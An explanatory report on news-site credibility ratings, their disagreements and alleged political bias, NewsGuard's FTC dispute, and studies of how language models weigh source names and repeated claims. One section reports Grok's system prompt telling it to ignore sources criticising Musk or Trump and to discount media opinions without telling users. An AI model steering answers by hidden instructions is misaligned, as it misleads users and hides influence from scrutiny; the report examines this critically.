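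That 68% probably overstates how far the raters agree. Most raters had not scored most sites (Ad Fontes had rated about 2% of them), so a program estimated the missing scores from other raters' scores, which means the estimates aren't independent opinions. Lin and colleagues produced several filled-in versions of the data and kept the one in which the raters' scores correlated most strongly. Some of the 16 columns were also averages or minimums of other columns, and the Iffy index comes from Media Bias/Fact Check. In simulations, the estimation method recovered missing scores fairly well, which supports using the combined scale for sites that few raters have scored.

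The plain correlations are better evidence because, except for those involving the Iffy index, they use only scores that raters actually gave. But even the best of them show only that raters agree. Lin and colleagues suggest that the agreement may reflect real differences in journalistic standards, but they did not test whether higher-rated sites were right more often. They also acknowledge that a bias shared by all the raters would carry over into the combined score.

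Combining even more raters can make their agreement look broader than it is. Science Feedback's dataset covers 24,118 sites and averages ratings from many sources, including Media Bias/Fact Check, Ad Fontes and the combined score by Lin and colleagues. That combined score already includes the other two, so the average counts their ratings more than once. This is the same mistake as treating a rewritten news story as independent confirmation. Some of the ratings also started as written descriptions. The French weekly *Courrier International* described the German tabloid *Bild* as having a circulation more impressive than its quality, and an analyst converted this into a score of 0.5.

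### Why the same cutoff gives different answers

Excluding bad sources requires a cutoff, and many researchers have used NewsGuard's 60 points, or 0.60 on the common scale. Lin and colleagues show that applying the same cutoff to other raters' scores would exclude 80% of the sites that the fact-checkers rated, but only 29% of those that Ad Fontes rated.

Part of that difference has nothing to do with strictness. The fact-checkers' 60 sites included 18 known for fake news and 22 for highly partisan coverage, so most of the sites were doubtful choices to begin with. The scores that different raters gave the same site are more informative:

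| Site | NewsGuard | Media Bias/Fact Check | Ad Fontes | Fact-checkers | Lasser's database | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Chicago Tribune | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Common Dreams | withheld | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.03 | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| Fox News | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Breitbart | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.18 | 0.00 | 0.30 |
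| Before It's News | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.06 |

The five raters nearly agree about Fox News, with scores between 0.48 and 0.61. But with a cutoff of 0.60, Fox News passes on Ad Fontes's score and fails on the other four. A system using that cutoff could report that the raters were split even though their scores were close.

The raters really disagree about Common Dreams, a progressive news site. Media Bias/Fact Check gave it 0.75 and the fact-checkers gave it 0.03, possibly because the fact-checkers stated how much they trusted the site, and people may distrust a strongly partisan outlet even when its facts are mostly right. Its combined score of 0.54 is almost the same as Fox News's 0.53, although the raters agree that Fox News is middling. The combined score alone doesn't show this difference, so it would be better to store the separate scores and, where they are far apart,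 give the rating little weight and examine the article more closely.

Raters can agree well about which sites are unreliable if each uses a cutoff suited to its own scale. *Social media sharing by political elites* (2022), the paper that introduced Lasser's database, compared the database's "unreliable" label with NewsGuard scores below 60 for 1,677 sites. Agreement was 0.84 on a measure where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance.

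The Italian comparison was less encouraging. Of the 31 sites, NewsGuard and the Global Disinformation Index both passed 20 and both failed four, while NewsGuard passed seven that the Index failed. They therefore agreed on 77% of the sites, but would have agreed on about 61% if each had assigned its passes and fails at random. NewsGuard was more lenient in all seven disagreements, so the two may have ranked the sites similarly and differed mainly in how strict they were. A sample of 31 sites from one country is weak evidence about the raters in general.

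A cutoff between trustworthy and untrustworthy sites also makes ratings less stable over time. In *Best practices for source-based research on misinformation and news trustworthiness using NewsGuard*, Lühring, Metzler and colleagues (2025) found that NewsGuard's scores and coverage had changed relatively little since 2022, particularly for the United States, France, Italy, Germany and Canada. They still warn against sorting sites into "trustworthy" and "untrustworthy". Lasser, a co-author, says in Complexity Science Hub's *NewsGuard study finds no bias against conservative news outlets* that changes in the database can then cause large swings in how much untrustworthy information a study appears to find. Lasser recommends using the full score where possible.

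A site that NewsGuard scores at 62.5 drops to 55 if it stops labelling its advertising, and so goes from credible to unreliable although its reporting hasn't changed. If the site is popular, thousands of links change category with it. NewsGuard used to show readers a green mark for scores of 60 and above and a red one for lower scores, but later replaced the colours with the number (*Note to Users*). Science Feedback recommends five bands for its own scores, so a small change can still move a site into the next band, but not from trusted to untrusted.

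### Which incident sources have a rating

NewsGuard says its ratings cover publishers that account for more than 95% of online engagement with news, but much of what people link to isn't news. *A longitudinal analysis of misinformation, polarization and toxicity on Bluesky* (2025) looked at about 6.2 million posts with links on the social network Bluesky and could match only 16% of them to a NewsGuard score and 13.6% to a Media Bias/Fact Check political rating. Evidence about AI incidents probably resembles those links more than it resembles news stories.

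The schemes mostly don't cover posts on X and in forums. NewsGuard doesn't score sites that mainly host unvetted material from their users, and calls them platforms instead. Science Feedback, which scores sites using fact-checks of individual pages, leaves out social media because one score for so many different authors would be "meaningless". Lin and colleagues excluded 12 sites that people don't usually think of as news, including youtube.com, facebook.com, medium.com, wordpress.com and blogspot.com. The last three host many personal blogs, where an engineer might first describe a failure. NewsGuard does rate some individual sources on social media and other platforms, but someone who posts about a deleted database for the first time is unlikely to be among them.

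arXiv, where researchers post papers before peer review, would seem to fit NewsGuard's description of a platform as well. Aggregators that do score academic sites can be too generous. Science Feedback's inputs give the top mark to 6,246 research centres simply because they appear in a ranking of such centres. A preprint on a research centre's website would benefit from that mark, and the same preprint on arXiv might not.

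These schemes don't suit court dockets, which have no headlines to check and no corrections policy, and which contain the claims of both sides. A company's own newsroom would probably score highly on NewsGuard's tests, since the owner is obvious, the site may carry no outside advertising and it often names a press contact. That score would show that readers know who is speaking, but it would show very little about whether the company has left out the worst part of the incident. Lin and colleagues avoided this problem for two large technology companies by excluding google.com and apple.com.

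Specialist newsletters can get a rating only if someone selects them. Ad Fontes chooses sources based on their reach, existing lists and user requests, and had fully rated 2,952 websites and print publications by July 2026. Media Bias/Fact Check's *About This Data* reports 9,850 active sources, some submitted by users. A newsletter read by a few thousand engineers could easily be missing from both.

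Gaps in rating coverage also depend on geography. *Friends as Sensors* (2026), a study of links on X, notes that NewsGuard's coverage concentrates on North America and Western Europe. The most shared sites without a score in its data included several genuine news outlets from Kenya, Nigeria and India. If a Nairobi newspaper reported that a lender's AI model was wrongly rejecting applicants, a system that required a rating might discard the only outlet that had interviewed the applicants.

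How software handles a missing score can matter more than the ratings. To turn the Iffy index into numbers, Lin and colleagues gave 0 to every site on the list and 1 to every other site. As a result, the conspiracy site whatdoesitmean.com got a perfect 1.00 in that column, while Media Bias/Fact Check gave it 0.11 and the fact-checkers gave it 0.00. Giving unrated sites a zero would misjudge the Nairobi newspaper just as badly. It is safer to record that no rating exists and judge the source on what it knows about the incident.

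### One score for many articles

Even a well-chosen score for a whole website assumes that its articles are equally good, which Lin and colleagues concede is rarely if ever true. They give the example of low-quality sites that reprint Associated Press stories. If such a site reprinted an AP report about a robotaxi, a system that weighted sources by site would give the text less weight there than on a higher-rated site. Daily Kos has a combined score of 0.41, but a user's post there gave the rogue-drone correction in detail.

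The way raters calculate a site's score can make it a worse guide to any single article. Ad Fontes gives bad articles extra weight because it considers a source highly unreliable if even 5% of its content is inaccurate or fabricated. That is sensible for someone choosing what to read every day. It is less helpful for judging one article, since about 95 in every 100 articles from such a source would not have that fault.

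The sample may also be weak evidence of how well an outlet covers AI. A reviewer who reads five stories, or fifteen prominent ones, may see only political stories. The outlet's score then also applies to its technology desk, whose reporters and editors may be better or worse than their colleagues.

Scoring each article would solve part of this. Ad Fontes sells machine-learning scores for about 150,000 articles a day from publishers its analysts have already rated. These scores differ from the analysts' own by about four points on average. Such a score can separate a careful report from a rant on the same site, but it would have helped much less with the rogue drone story, because a careful article could accurately quote a colonel who was wrong.

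### Matching the scheme to the use

The Iffy index is useful for a blocklist because it is free and needs no cutoff, but it inherits any mistakes Media Bias/Fact Check makes. A second, independent rater is therefore worth having. For example, Media Bias/Fact Check gave Before It's News 0.42, while every other rater that scored it on a scale put it at or near zero.

A rating scheme's licence can also limit which ratings may be shown to readers. NewsGuard charges for its data and allowed Lin and colleagues to publish only five example scores, so the table above has a gap. They also had to leave NewsGuard out of the combined score they released, though they report that including it made little difference. A developer who weights answers by NewsGuard scores might therefore be unable to publish the scores outsiders would need to check the weighting.

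The total score may be the least useful part of a rating for weighting sources. NewsGuard also gives the result of each of its nine tests, so a developer could use only those on false content, sourcing and corrections. The anonymous security blog would then lose points for its missing corrections, but not for hiding its author's name. The author's identity may still matter, but mostly for judging how they could know what happened inside the product, which none of the nine tests covers.

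## Checking ratings for bias and following it into answers

Using only some of a rater's tests, or switching to another rater, would change which publishers score highest. Whatever a developer chooses, people whose preferred outlet loses points will probably call the result biased. That complaint can mean several things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

### Three meanings of bias

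A gap in averages means one group of publishers scores lower than another. Unequal error means the rater scores one of two equally accurate publishers lower because of the group it belongs to. Slanted criteria are rules that a rater applies equally to everyone, but that reward something one kind of publisher tends to have for reasons unrelated to accuracy.

The left and right can have different average ratings even when the rater treats every outlet fairly. Suppose large outlets deserve a score of 80 and small ones a score of 40, and the rater gives them those scores. If the left has three large and three small outlets, its average is 60. If the right has three large outlets and seventeen small ones, its average is 46. Equal averages wouldn't prove fairness either. A rater who gave both sides the same average would be overrating whichever side published more falsehoods.

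Slanted criteria can produce larger errors for some sources than for others, even when every analyst is scrupulous. For example, the accurate but anonymous security blog would score 57.5 under NewsGuard's rules even if no analyst disliked it. NewsGuard could fairly reply that anonymous owners often have hidden interests, so disclosure is a useful clue to accuracy. Whether it is a good clue is a factual question, and the answer may differ between newspapers and engineers' blogs.

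Someone testing for unequal error would need a measure of accuracy that doesn't come from the rater. They could choose left-leaning and right-leaning outlets with the same score, remove the outlets' names from a random sample of articles, and have a politically mixed team check the claims. If the left-leaning outlets got 8 claims in 100 wrong and the right-leaning outlets got 4 in 100 wrong, the rater would be too harsh on the right or too lenient on the left.

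### What agreement between raters can rule out

Lin and colleagues found that six sets of ratings mostly agree. That agreement doesn't rule out bias, because a bias the raters share makes them agree more.

Suppose two raters each give a site a score equal to its true accuracy plus a random error. Their errors are unrelated and vary from site to site as much as accuracy does. The correlation between their scores is then 0.50, because half of the variation in each score comes from accuracy, which both raters measure. Now suppose both raters also deduct the same points from a site for something unrelated to accuracy, such as an amateurish design, and that this deduction varies just as much. Two thirds of the variation in each score is now shared, so the correlation between the raters rises to 0.67, but each score's correlation with accuracy falls from 0.71 to 0.58.

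Agreement between raters does count against a bias that only one of them has. If NewsGuard alone marked down conservative sites, other raters should score those sites noticeably higher. But Media Bias/Fact Check and Ad Fontes give Breitbart almost the same score as NewsGuard does. Ad Fontes is a useful check because its panels always include an analyst from the right. The agreement is only mild evidence, though, because the raters' scales don't match exactly.

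Some of the agreement is also less independent than it looks. *From alternative conceptions of honesty to alternative facts* (2022) lists Media Bias/Fact Check among the sources for the database that Lasser and colleagues compiled. Three of the six sets that Lin and colleagues compared, including the Iffy index, therefore contain that site's judgements, and any slant in those judgements would appear three times.

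### The evidence on political slant

*Affective and interactional polarization align across countries* (2023) looked at the news sites that Twitter users linked to in the United States, Britain, Canada, Germany, France and Italy. In all six countries, users on the political right linked to sources with lower average NewsGuard scores than users on the left did.

The headline of Complexity Science Hub's news release *NewsGuard* (2025), "Study Finds No Bias Against Conservative News Outlets", claims more than the study it reports can support. People who want to show that the gap is fair can cite the release. The study, by Lühring and colleagues, measured how stable NewsGuard's ratings are over time, how complete their coverage is in different countries, and how useful its labels for politics and topic are. None of these measurements shows whether equally accurate outlets on the left and right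 get equal scores.

The study does have evidence against one kind of unfairness, in which a rater could make conservative media look bad by rating their worst sites and ignoring their best. The researchers checked by hand for missing sites in the United States, Britain and Germany, and found that NewsGuard had missed almost none with substantial traffic. Those it had missed didn't lean systematically towards either side.

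Jula Lühring, the first author, made a more cautious claim than the headline. According to Complexity Science Hub, she called an inherent bias against conservative sources unlikely and said that the US has a flood of right-wing sites that tend not to follow professional editorial practices. She said that judging those sites by NewsGuard's criteria gives an "objectively lower" result. This plausibly explains the gap, but it assumes the criteria are sound, so it doesn't address the objection that the criteria themselves are slanted. *Friends as Sensors* nevertheless cites the study for the view that editorial practice, rather than rater bias, explains the low scores.

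Lühring also pointed to research showing that misinformation spreads mostly in right-wing circles. Such research supports NewsGuard only if it measures misinformation without using source ratings. The six-country Twitter study used NewsGuard's own scores, so using its result to defend those scores would be circular.

The critics mostly rely on low scores as well. Newsmax, a conservative cable network and website, has accused NewsGuard of bias since 2022. Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the FTC, said in December 2024 that NewsGuard "seems to give a free pass" to major left-leaning outlets. Courthouse News' *Judge signals reluctance to block broad FTC probe NewsGuard calls retaliation* mentions that One America News, another conservative network, has a score of 22.5. But a low score could be deserved. The Free Beacon's complaint about its story on Epic is better evidence, because it concerns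 whether NewsGuard got a particular fact wrong. Many such cases, from outlets on both sides, could establish a pattern, though one can't.

NewsGuard's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) responds to the charge of bias by comparing outlets' scores. Fox News scores higher than MSNBC, the Washington Examiner higher than the Daily Beast, and the Daily Caller higher than Daily Kos. These comparisons rule out the crudest charge, that NewsGuard simply ranks the left above the right. But NewsGuard picked the pairs, and a rater could take ten points off every conservative outlet and still leave Fox News ahead of MSNBC if Fox deserved to lead by more than ten points.

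NewsGuard also notes that, within a few months, one advocacy group accused it of bias against conservatives and another of favouring them. That doesn't show that NewsGuard is neutral, since one of the groups may have been right. Consortium News, on the left, sued NewsGuard for defamation after receiving low ratings. A federal court dismissed the case in March 2025 because the ratings were protected opinion, which doesn't mean they were correct.

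I don't think this evidence settles whether NewsGuard is biased. NewsGuard probably isn't choosing sites unfairly in the countries the researchers checked, and it doesn't look like an outlier among raters. It could still be penalizing conservative outlets moderately, perhaps as other raters do.

### Country, language and size

Complexity Science Hub gives average NewsGuard scores of 77 for Germany and Austria, 71 for Italy, 65 for France and 57 for the United States. These averages depend on which sites NewsGuard has rated, so a country with many small partisan sites will have a low average even if its main newspapers are excellent. This makes it risky for a developer to fill in missing scores with a country's average. An unrated American blog would get 57 and fall below NewsGuard's cutoff of 60, while an unrated German blog would get 77 and pass, even though nobody had assessed either site.

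Language limits coverage too. The six-country Twitter study used NewsGuard because other raters typically covered only English-language outlets, but NewsGuard still had no scores for Spain, Poland or Turkey. The database by Lasser and colleagues draws on three Italian debunking sites, and most of its other sources are American. A system that prefers rated sources could therefore drop a Polish newspaper's investigation and cite an American site's English summary of it.

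Some small publishers score well. In Germany, Austria, France and Italy, local news sources get the highest scores of any category, and they do well in all nine countries that Lühring and colleagues studied. A local newspaper usually has a named owner, an editor and a way of printing corrections. Newsletters, volunteer groups and engineers with blogs are most at risk from slanted criteria. For AI incidents, this risk probably matters more than political slant, because these publishers are often the first to describe a failure.

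Publishers can also raise their scores by changing their practices. NewsGuard reports that more than 2,000 websites have improved their transparency or credibility practices after dealing with its analysts. Some may have become more accurate as a result. But an outlet can earn points by adding an ownership page without changing its reporting, and outlets with staff to answer a rater's emails are more likely to add one.

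### NewsGuard's dispute with the FTC

NewsGuard sells its ratings to readers and to advertisers, who don't want their ads to appear beside false health advice or foreign propaganda. A low score can therefore cost a publisher money. NewsGuard says this explains Newsmax's campaign against it, since Newsmax competes for advertisers with conservative outlets that have higher scores.

In November 2024, Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner, wrote on X that NewsGuard and the Global Disinformation Index had led "collusive ad-boycotts". He became chairman in January 2025. On 20 May, the agency sent NewsGuard 31 requests for records going back to 2018, covering its ratings, methods, finances and customers.

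The agency and NewsGuard disagree about the reason for the investigation. Ferguson's *Order Denying Petition to Quash Civil Investigative Demand* describes an antitrust investigation into whether advertisers and agencies illegally agreed to use shared lists to keep advertising from certain publishers. The demand sent to NewsGuard was one of seventeen still outstanding, which Ferguson treats as evidence that the agency had not singled the company out. NewsGuard calls the investigation retaliation for its ratings. It says it has less than 0.1% of the market for tools that steer advertising away from certain publishers, and that its legal costs approached 30% of its revenue from those tools.

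The merger condition came from a separate case. In June 2025, the FTC proposed to let the advertising company Omnicom buy its rival Interpublic if the merged company did not direct advertising according to publishers' political or ideological viewpoints. Newsmax complained that Omnicom could still use NewsGuard, and in July it sent the FTC a letter asking for a broader rule. In September, the FTC widened its definition of such viewpoints to include views on "the veracity of news reporting" and "adherence to journalistic standards or ethics".

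Ferguson says the new wording responded to public comments and applies to every rating organisation. NewsGuard says only Newsmax and groups it funds asked for the change, although Ferguson's order also cites a comment from the British broadcaster GB News. Under the definition, a finding that a site invented a quotation seems to count as a viewpoint. If so, the definition would cover a perfectly accurate rater as well as a biased one.

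NewsGuard asked the agency to withdraw its demand in January 2026 and sued on 6 February, arguing that the FTC had violated its rights to free speech and protection from unreasonable searches. Its lawyer told the court that NewsGuard had stopped publishing some reports on domestic misinformation, according to Courthouse News. The following month, Ferguson wrote that NewsGuard had not alleged any change in its speech. If the lawyer was right, political pressure can affect what a rater publishes, and developers who use ratings would have reason to check whether scores for politically powerful outlets rise after such a dispute.

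The FTC dropped the demand on 16 April, after three more advertising companies, Dentsu, WPP and Publicis, agreed to similar conditions. According to U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings*, those companies may still use such ratings when an advertiser explicitly asks for them. The FTC called the conditions "materially identical" to Omnicom's. If so, Omnicom's condition is narrower than the complete ban NewsGuard describes. A sixth large agency, Havas, later accepted a similar order, the FTC announced.

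Judge Dabney Friedrich refused to block the FTC's actions while the case continued, because NewsGuard had not shown irreparable harm. She left NewsGuard free to ask again, and it appealed. But in August 2025, a judge had blocked a similar FTC demand to Media Matters, a liberal media watchdog, and the D.C. Circuit left that block in place during the agency's appeal in *Media Matters for America v. Federal Trade Commission* (2025). The D.C. Circuit heard NewsGuard's appeal in October 2026, and Law360 reported that the judges questioned NewsGuard's lawyer about harm. The appeal appears to be undecided as of early December.

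A ruling probably won't help a developer decide whether to trust the ratings. NewsGuard argues that the FTC's actions would be unconstitutional even if its ratings were biased, so it could win without anyone testing their accuracy. It could also lose for reasons unrelated to accuracy, such as failing to show enough harm.

### How a rater's bias could reach an answer

Bias laundering occurs only if several things happen in sequence. Suppose the anonymous security blog reports that a bank's chatbot leaked customers' account details, and the bank denies it.

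The process starts when a criterion lowers the blog's score for missing information, such as the owner's name. This passes on a bias only if that information is a poor guide to the blog's accuracy. Raters certainly deduct points for such omissions, as NewsGuard did with the Free Beacon. The claim that the publishers who lose points are just as accurate as others has been argued but not established.

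The score affects an answer only if a system then uses it. A cutoff of 60 would exclude the blog, at 57.5. If the system weighted sources instead, the deduction would have to be large enough to change which account the model relies on. NewsGuard's own chatbot filters sources in this way, but it is unclear how far general-purpose chatbots do, because NewsGuard and the AI companies have made conflicting statements.

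Next, the missing or discounted page has to change the answer. Excluding the blog will make little difference if a well-rated newspaper has independently confirmed the leak, but if the blog is the only source, the model may report just the bank's denial. For this to count as laundering, the answer must also leave out the rater's role. NewsGuard's chatbot carries the company's name, so its users at least know who chose the sources. There is still no evidence that an outside rating has changed a general chatbot's answer without this being disclosed.

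In the last step, someone might post the model's answer online, where another developer collects it as training text. For the bias to survive, the answer would have to get through the developer's filters and be common enough to outweigh other accounts of the leak. This is plausible but has mostly been argued rather than shown. Old ratings could also shape new ones more directly, and part of that has already happened. *NELA-GT-2018* (2019), a collection of news articles for misinformation research, presents assessments by NewsGuard and other raters as "ground truth". A program trained on those labels would learn to imitate the raters, including their mistakes. Yang and Menczer have shown that language models will also rate news sites when asked. Nobody appears to have followed one rater's bias from a criterion into an answer and back into a later rating.

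### When a developer sets trust by hand

Developers can also tell a model which sources to distrust without using a rater at all. xAI's Grok provides the best-known cases.

In February 2025, users discovered that Grok's system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) included an instruction to ignore sources saying that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Musk runs xAI, which develops Grok. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, confirmed on X that the instruction was real. He said that an employee had added it without asking for approval, that Musk was not involved, and that the company removed it once users pointed it out. TechCrunch and The Verge covered the episode.

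Grok's instruction was worse than a bad rating in that it selected sources by their conclusions. A rater scores a newspaper before it publishes a new claim, but under this instruction a newspaper was acceptable only until it criticised one of two people.

xAI began publishing Grok's system prompts in May 2025, after what it called an unauthorised change led the chatbot to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. The published instructions told Grok not to "blindly defer to mainstream authority or media". A version from July told it to assume that "subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased", and added that it need not repeat this to the user.

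The July instruction comes close to laundering, because it told the model to discount a class of sources without mentioning it. In xAI's favour, the instruction covered opinions and not factual reporting, and it also asked Grok to find sources representing all parties. xAI published the prompt, which let outsiders criticise it, but someone reading a reply on X would not have known that the instruction existed. The instruction's effect on Grok's answers is uncertain. When xAI apologised for antisemitic posts that Grok made that month, it blamed other instructions.

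### Two checks on a working system

The label-swap test shows how much a source's name affects an answer. The tester gives the model the same text twice, under different names, and compares its confidence in the claim. Here is an invented example using two reports of the chatbot leak:

| Text | Confidence under a newspaper's name | Confidence under a blog's name |
|---|---|---|
| Report with screenshots | 80% | 60% |
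| Report without screenshots | 65% | 45% |

In this example, changing the publisher's name moves the model's confidence by 20 points, while adding the screenshots moves it by 15. Whether 20 points is too much depends on how often each publisher is right about such claims, which the test doesn't measure.

A source's name can affect a model even without a rating, so the tester should isolate the rating's effect by keeping the names and swapping the scores. If the system excludes low-rated sites, the tester has to swap the scores before the filter runs. Otherwise, the excluded pages never reach the model and the test misses the largest effect. The tester should also remove bylines and other clues from the text, or the model may recognise the real publisher.

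The other check is to remove one rater at a time. Suppose a warehouse robot injures a worker. A local newspaper reports the worker's claim that the robot ignored the stop button, and a trade website reports the manufacturer's claim that the worker entered a closed area. The system averages three raters' scores and puts the higher-scoring source's account first. Raters A, B and C give the newspaper 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, and the trade website 0.7, 0.6 and 0.8.

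| Raters in use | Newspaper's average | Trade website's average | Account that comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 0.60 | 0.70 | Manufacturer's |
| B and C | 0.45 | 0.70 | Manufacturer's |
| A and C | 0.50 | 0.75 | Manufacturer's |
| A and B | 0.85 | 0.65 | Worker's |

The order depends entirely on rater C. C may have noticed fabricated stories that the others missed, but someone should read C's reasons before the system relies on C's ratings. Repeating the check on many questions is more informative. If removing C changes 12 out of 100 answers, and 11 of those 12 had favoured manufacturers over workers, C's ratings probably have a slant that matters for AI incidents.

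Removing a rater works only if its judgements leave the system too. A developer who drops Media Bias/Fact Check but keeps the Iffy index and the database by Lasser and colleagues has kept many of the same judgements. Lasser and colleagues compiled that database for *Social media sharing by political elites* to check their use of NewsGuard against ratings NewsGuard had not produced.

Removing or replacing one rater will not reveal a bias that all the raters share. If raters A, B and C all deduct points from sites with anonymous owners, the answer may stay the same whichever one the developer drops. If the raters supply separate results for each test, the developer can remove the ownership test from all of them at once and see which answers change.

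## What models already do with source names

If a developer who distrusts every rater leaves ratings out, the model still sees who published each document. Several research teams have found that publishers' names affect which articles models choose and which they cite. This tendency to favour a statement because of the name attached to it, even when the content stays the same, is called source preference. A system without ratings is therefore not neutral, because the model still has preferences it acquired in training, and these have no published criteria.

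### Preferences among invented sources

Real newspapers have reputations, which makes it hard to tell whether a model trusts newspapers in general or just the famous ones. Schuster and colleagues therefore invented both the sources and the facts. They built 7,440 pairs of tables about fictional people, buildings, companies and other things. The tables in each pair gave different but equally plausible answers for one detail, such as a date of birth. The researchers credited the tables to invented government agencies, newspapers, social media users or named individuals, then asked 13 open-weight models, which anyone can download, to choose between the two answers.

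A model may lean towards one answer before it sees any source, so the researchers measured how far the names moved it:

SP = P(A | tables with source names) − P(A | tables without source names)

The source preference (SP) is the probability the model gives answer A when the tables include source names, minus the probability it gives A without them. Suppose a model gives one date of birth a probability of 55% when neither table has a source. If the probability rises to 70% when that table is attributed to a civil registry and the other to a social media user, the preference for the registry is 15 percentage points. Schuster and colleagues averaged this difference over all the pairs. They showed each pair in both orders because models also favour answers based on their position on the page.

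Overall, the models preferred government agencies, then newspapers, then individuals and social media users. Eleven of the 13 preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual. The models also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and users with more followers, while a person's age, gender or academic title made little difference.

This order often makes sense, since a civil registry is probably more reliable on a date of birth than a stranger online. It suits AI incidents less well, because the only witness may be a customer with a social media account. The experiment left out companies, so it doesn't show whether a model would give more weight to a developer's denial than to a customer's post.

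When given the option "Can't be answered", eight of the 13 models assigned it less than 13% of the probability, even though the unattributed tables contained nothing that could determine the answer. This is poor calibration, and adding source names changed it only slightly for most models.

### One story, many copies

Repetition could reverse models' order of preference among sources. Schuster and colleagues paired one table from a government agency with a conflicting claim from social media, which they presented in three ways.

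| How the social media claim appeared | Average change in preference |
|---|---|
| One user's table, shown twice | 30.0 points |
| Two users, each with an identical table | 33.9 points |
| Two users, both credited on a single table | 6.2 points |

When the table appeared twice, every model came to prefer the social media claim, even when both copies came from the same user. When a single table came from two users, the models still preferred the government's claim. Adding a second copy shifted their preferences about five times as much as adding a second user, although a second user should matter more.

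Models may favour a claim because many sources repeat it, which is a serious problem for AI incidents, where many sites often copy one story. Suppose an engineer posts logs suggesting that a company's agent deleted customers' files, and eight news sites reprint the company's denial. A search returns nine documents with only two origins, and the model may favour the denial because it appears eight times. If the sites had copied the engineer's post instead, the model might have favoured the engineer's claim for the same reason. Source ratings wouldn't correct this, since all eight sites could deserve high scores.

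The effect may be weaker for real news, because rewritten articles differ more than identical tables do. Schuster and colleagues didn't test rewrites.

They tested two remedies. The first was an instruction to assess the sources' credibility and not let simple repetition influence the choice. This helped, but in most cases it didn't restore the original order. The second was fine-tuning, or further training. They trained Gemma-3-4B, one of the smallest models, to answer questions with a repeated table the way the original model answered them without the repetition.

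Combined with an instruction to consider credibility, the training reduced the repetition effect by 79.2%, from 45.9 points to 9.55, in tests of a government table against one with no source. The model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the government table. The improvement also extended to types of source not included in the training. The result covers only one small model answering multiple-choice questions about tables.

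Schuster and colleagues acknowledge that removing duplicates from the model's input would have worked just as well in this experiment. Duplicates are harder to identify among real articles, which rarely match word for word, and a crude filter could discard a second witness's account because it resembles the first. It is safer to trace each article to its origin and tell the model which articles share an origin.

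### Real outlets under swapped names

*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 3,855 news events from AllSides, a website that collects left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning coverage of the same story. For each event, a model read one article of each kind and picked one. The researchers hid the outlets' names, showed them, or swapped them between articles.

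Showing or swapping the outlets' names substantially changed which articles the models selected. They selected right-leaning articles much more often under the name of a left-leaning or centrist outlet. The larger models mostly favoured such outlets, while the smaller ones had weaker preferences. The names also added to an existing skew against right-leaning articles, so hiding the names would have removed only part of the skew.

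Dai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Media Source Matters More Than Content*, found a similar pattern in citations. They gave five models 1,340 questions, each with one left-leaning and one right-leaning article about the same event, and counted which articles the answers cited. Their index is the number of left-leaning citations minus the number of right-leaning ones, divided by the total. It ranged from about 5% for Qwen2.5-7B to 10.6% for Qwen2.5-14B, with GPT-4o at 9.2%. An index of 10% means 55 left-leaning citations for every 45 right-leaning ones, a modest lean that could still add up over millions of answers.

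Removing the outlets' names reduced the lean, and swapping them almost reversed it. The models recognised the outlets. GPT-4o identified an article's political side 64% of the time from the text alone, but nearly always from the outlet's name alone.

The lean seems to arise when the model selects sources to cite. Dai and colleagues also tested six standard retrieval programs, which rank documents by how well they match a question, and found little lean in either direction. A developer who checks only which pages the search returns could therefore miss the lean.

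Neither experiment shows that the models chose badly, because the researchers didn't check which articles were more accurate, and an outlet's name can be useful evidence. Dai and colleagues argue against removing names because that would make unreliable pages harder to spot. For AI incidents, removing names would also hide whether a statement came from the company that holds the logs or from someone who had only read about the event.

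Some of the models' source preferences depend on the subject. In a separate experiment, Khan and colleagues attached the names of journals and conferences to research papers. The models chose the New England Journal of Medicine in 96% of comparisons when the papers were about medicine, but in only 19% when they were about computer vision. This resembles a sensible judgement of each source's expertise. The effect was weaker for news outlets, so a model may not give a specialist technology site much extra weight when reporting on a software failure.

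Other preferences are harder to defend. GPT-4.1-Nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check in 80% of comparisons under its full name, but in only 53% under its handle on X. Many incidents first become public on X, where a model may fail to connect a reporter's or agency's account with the organisation behind it. Khan and colleagues warn that impostors could exploit the same weakness by choosing names that look like trusted ones.

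The developer's training choices also affect these preferences. Khan and colleagues found markedly different preferences in two models that shared a base, Llama-3.1-8B, but had different later training. A company can therefore unintentionally change which sources its model favours, even if it uses no outside rating. If the model then presents its answer as neutral, the reader has much the same problem as with bias laundering, except that there is no rater to name.

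### Models as raters of news sites

Yang and Menczer directly asked nine models to rate the credibility of 7,523 news sites from 0 to 1, given the sites' web addresses. They compared the ratings with the combined score that Lin and colleagues had built from six sets of human ratings.

The average rank correlation between two models was 0.79 on the 3,077 sites that every model rated. The average correlation between a model and the human experts was 0.50. Yang and Menczer suggest that the models agree so closely because they learned from much of the same text. Ratings of a publisher from three models are therefore a poor substitute for ratings from three human raters.

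Some of the errors came from misidentifying the source. Five of the nine models mistook aldf.com, the website of the American Lyme Disease Foundation, for the website of the Animal Legal Defense Fund. A reader who saw only the rating could not have noticed the mistake.

To test for political slant, Yang and Menczer subtracted the experts' score from the model's score for each site. By default, the difference was significantly higher for left-leaning sites than for right-leaning ones in seven of the nine models. Every model favoured right-leaning sites when told that it identified as a Republican, and all but one favoured left-leaning sites when told that it identified as a Democrat. If a chatbot adapts to its user's politics, two people who ask about the same incident could get answers that rely on different newspapers, though the study didn't test answers.

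Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025), in *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, gave six models the text of 2,286 news homepages and asked whether each site was reliable. The models agreed with NewsGuard on 85% to 97% of the sites it considers unreliable. They were worse at recognising reliable sites. GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Maverick rejected about a third of those NewsGuard considers reliable. A developer who let either model choose the approved sources would exclude many reliable publishers.

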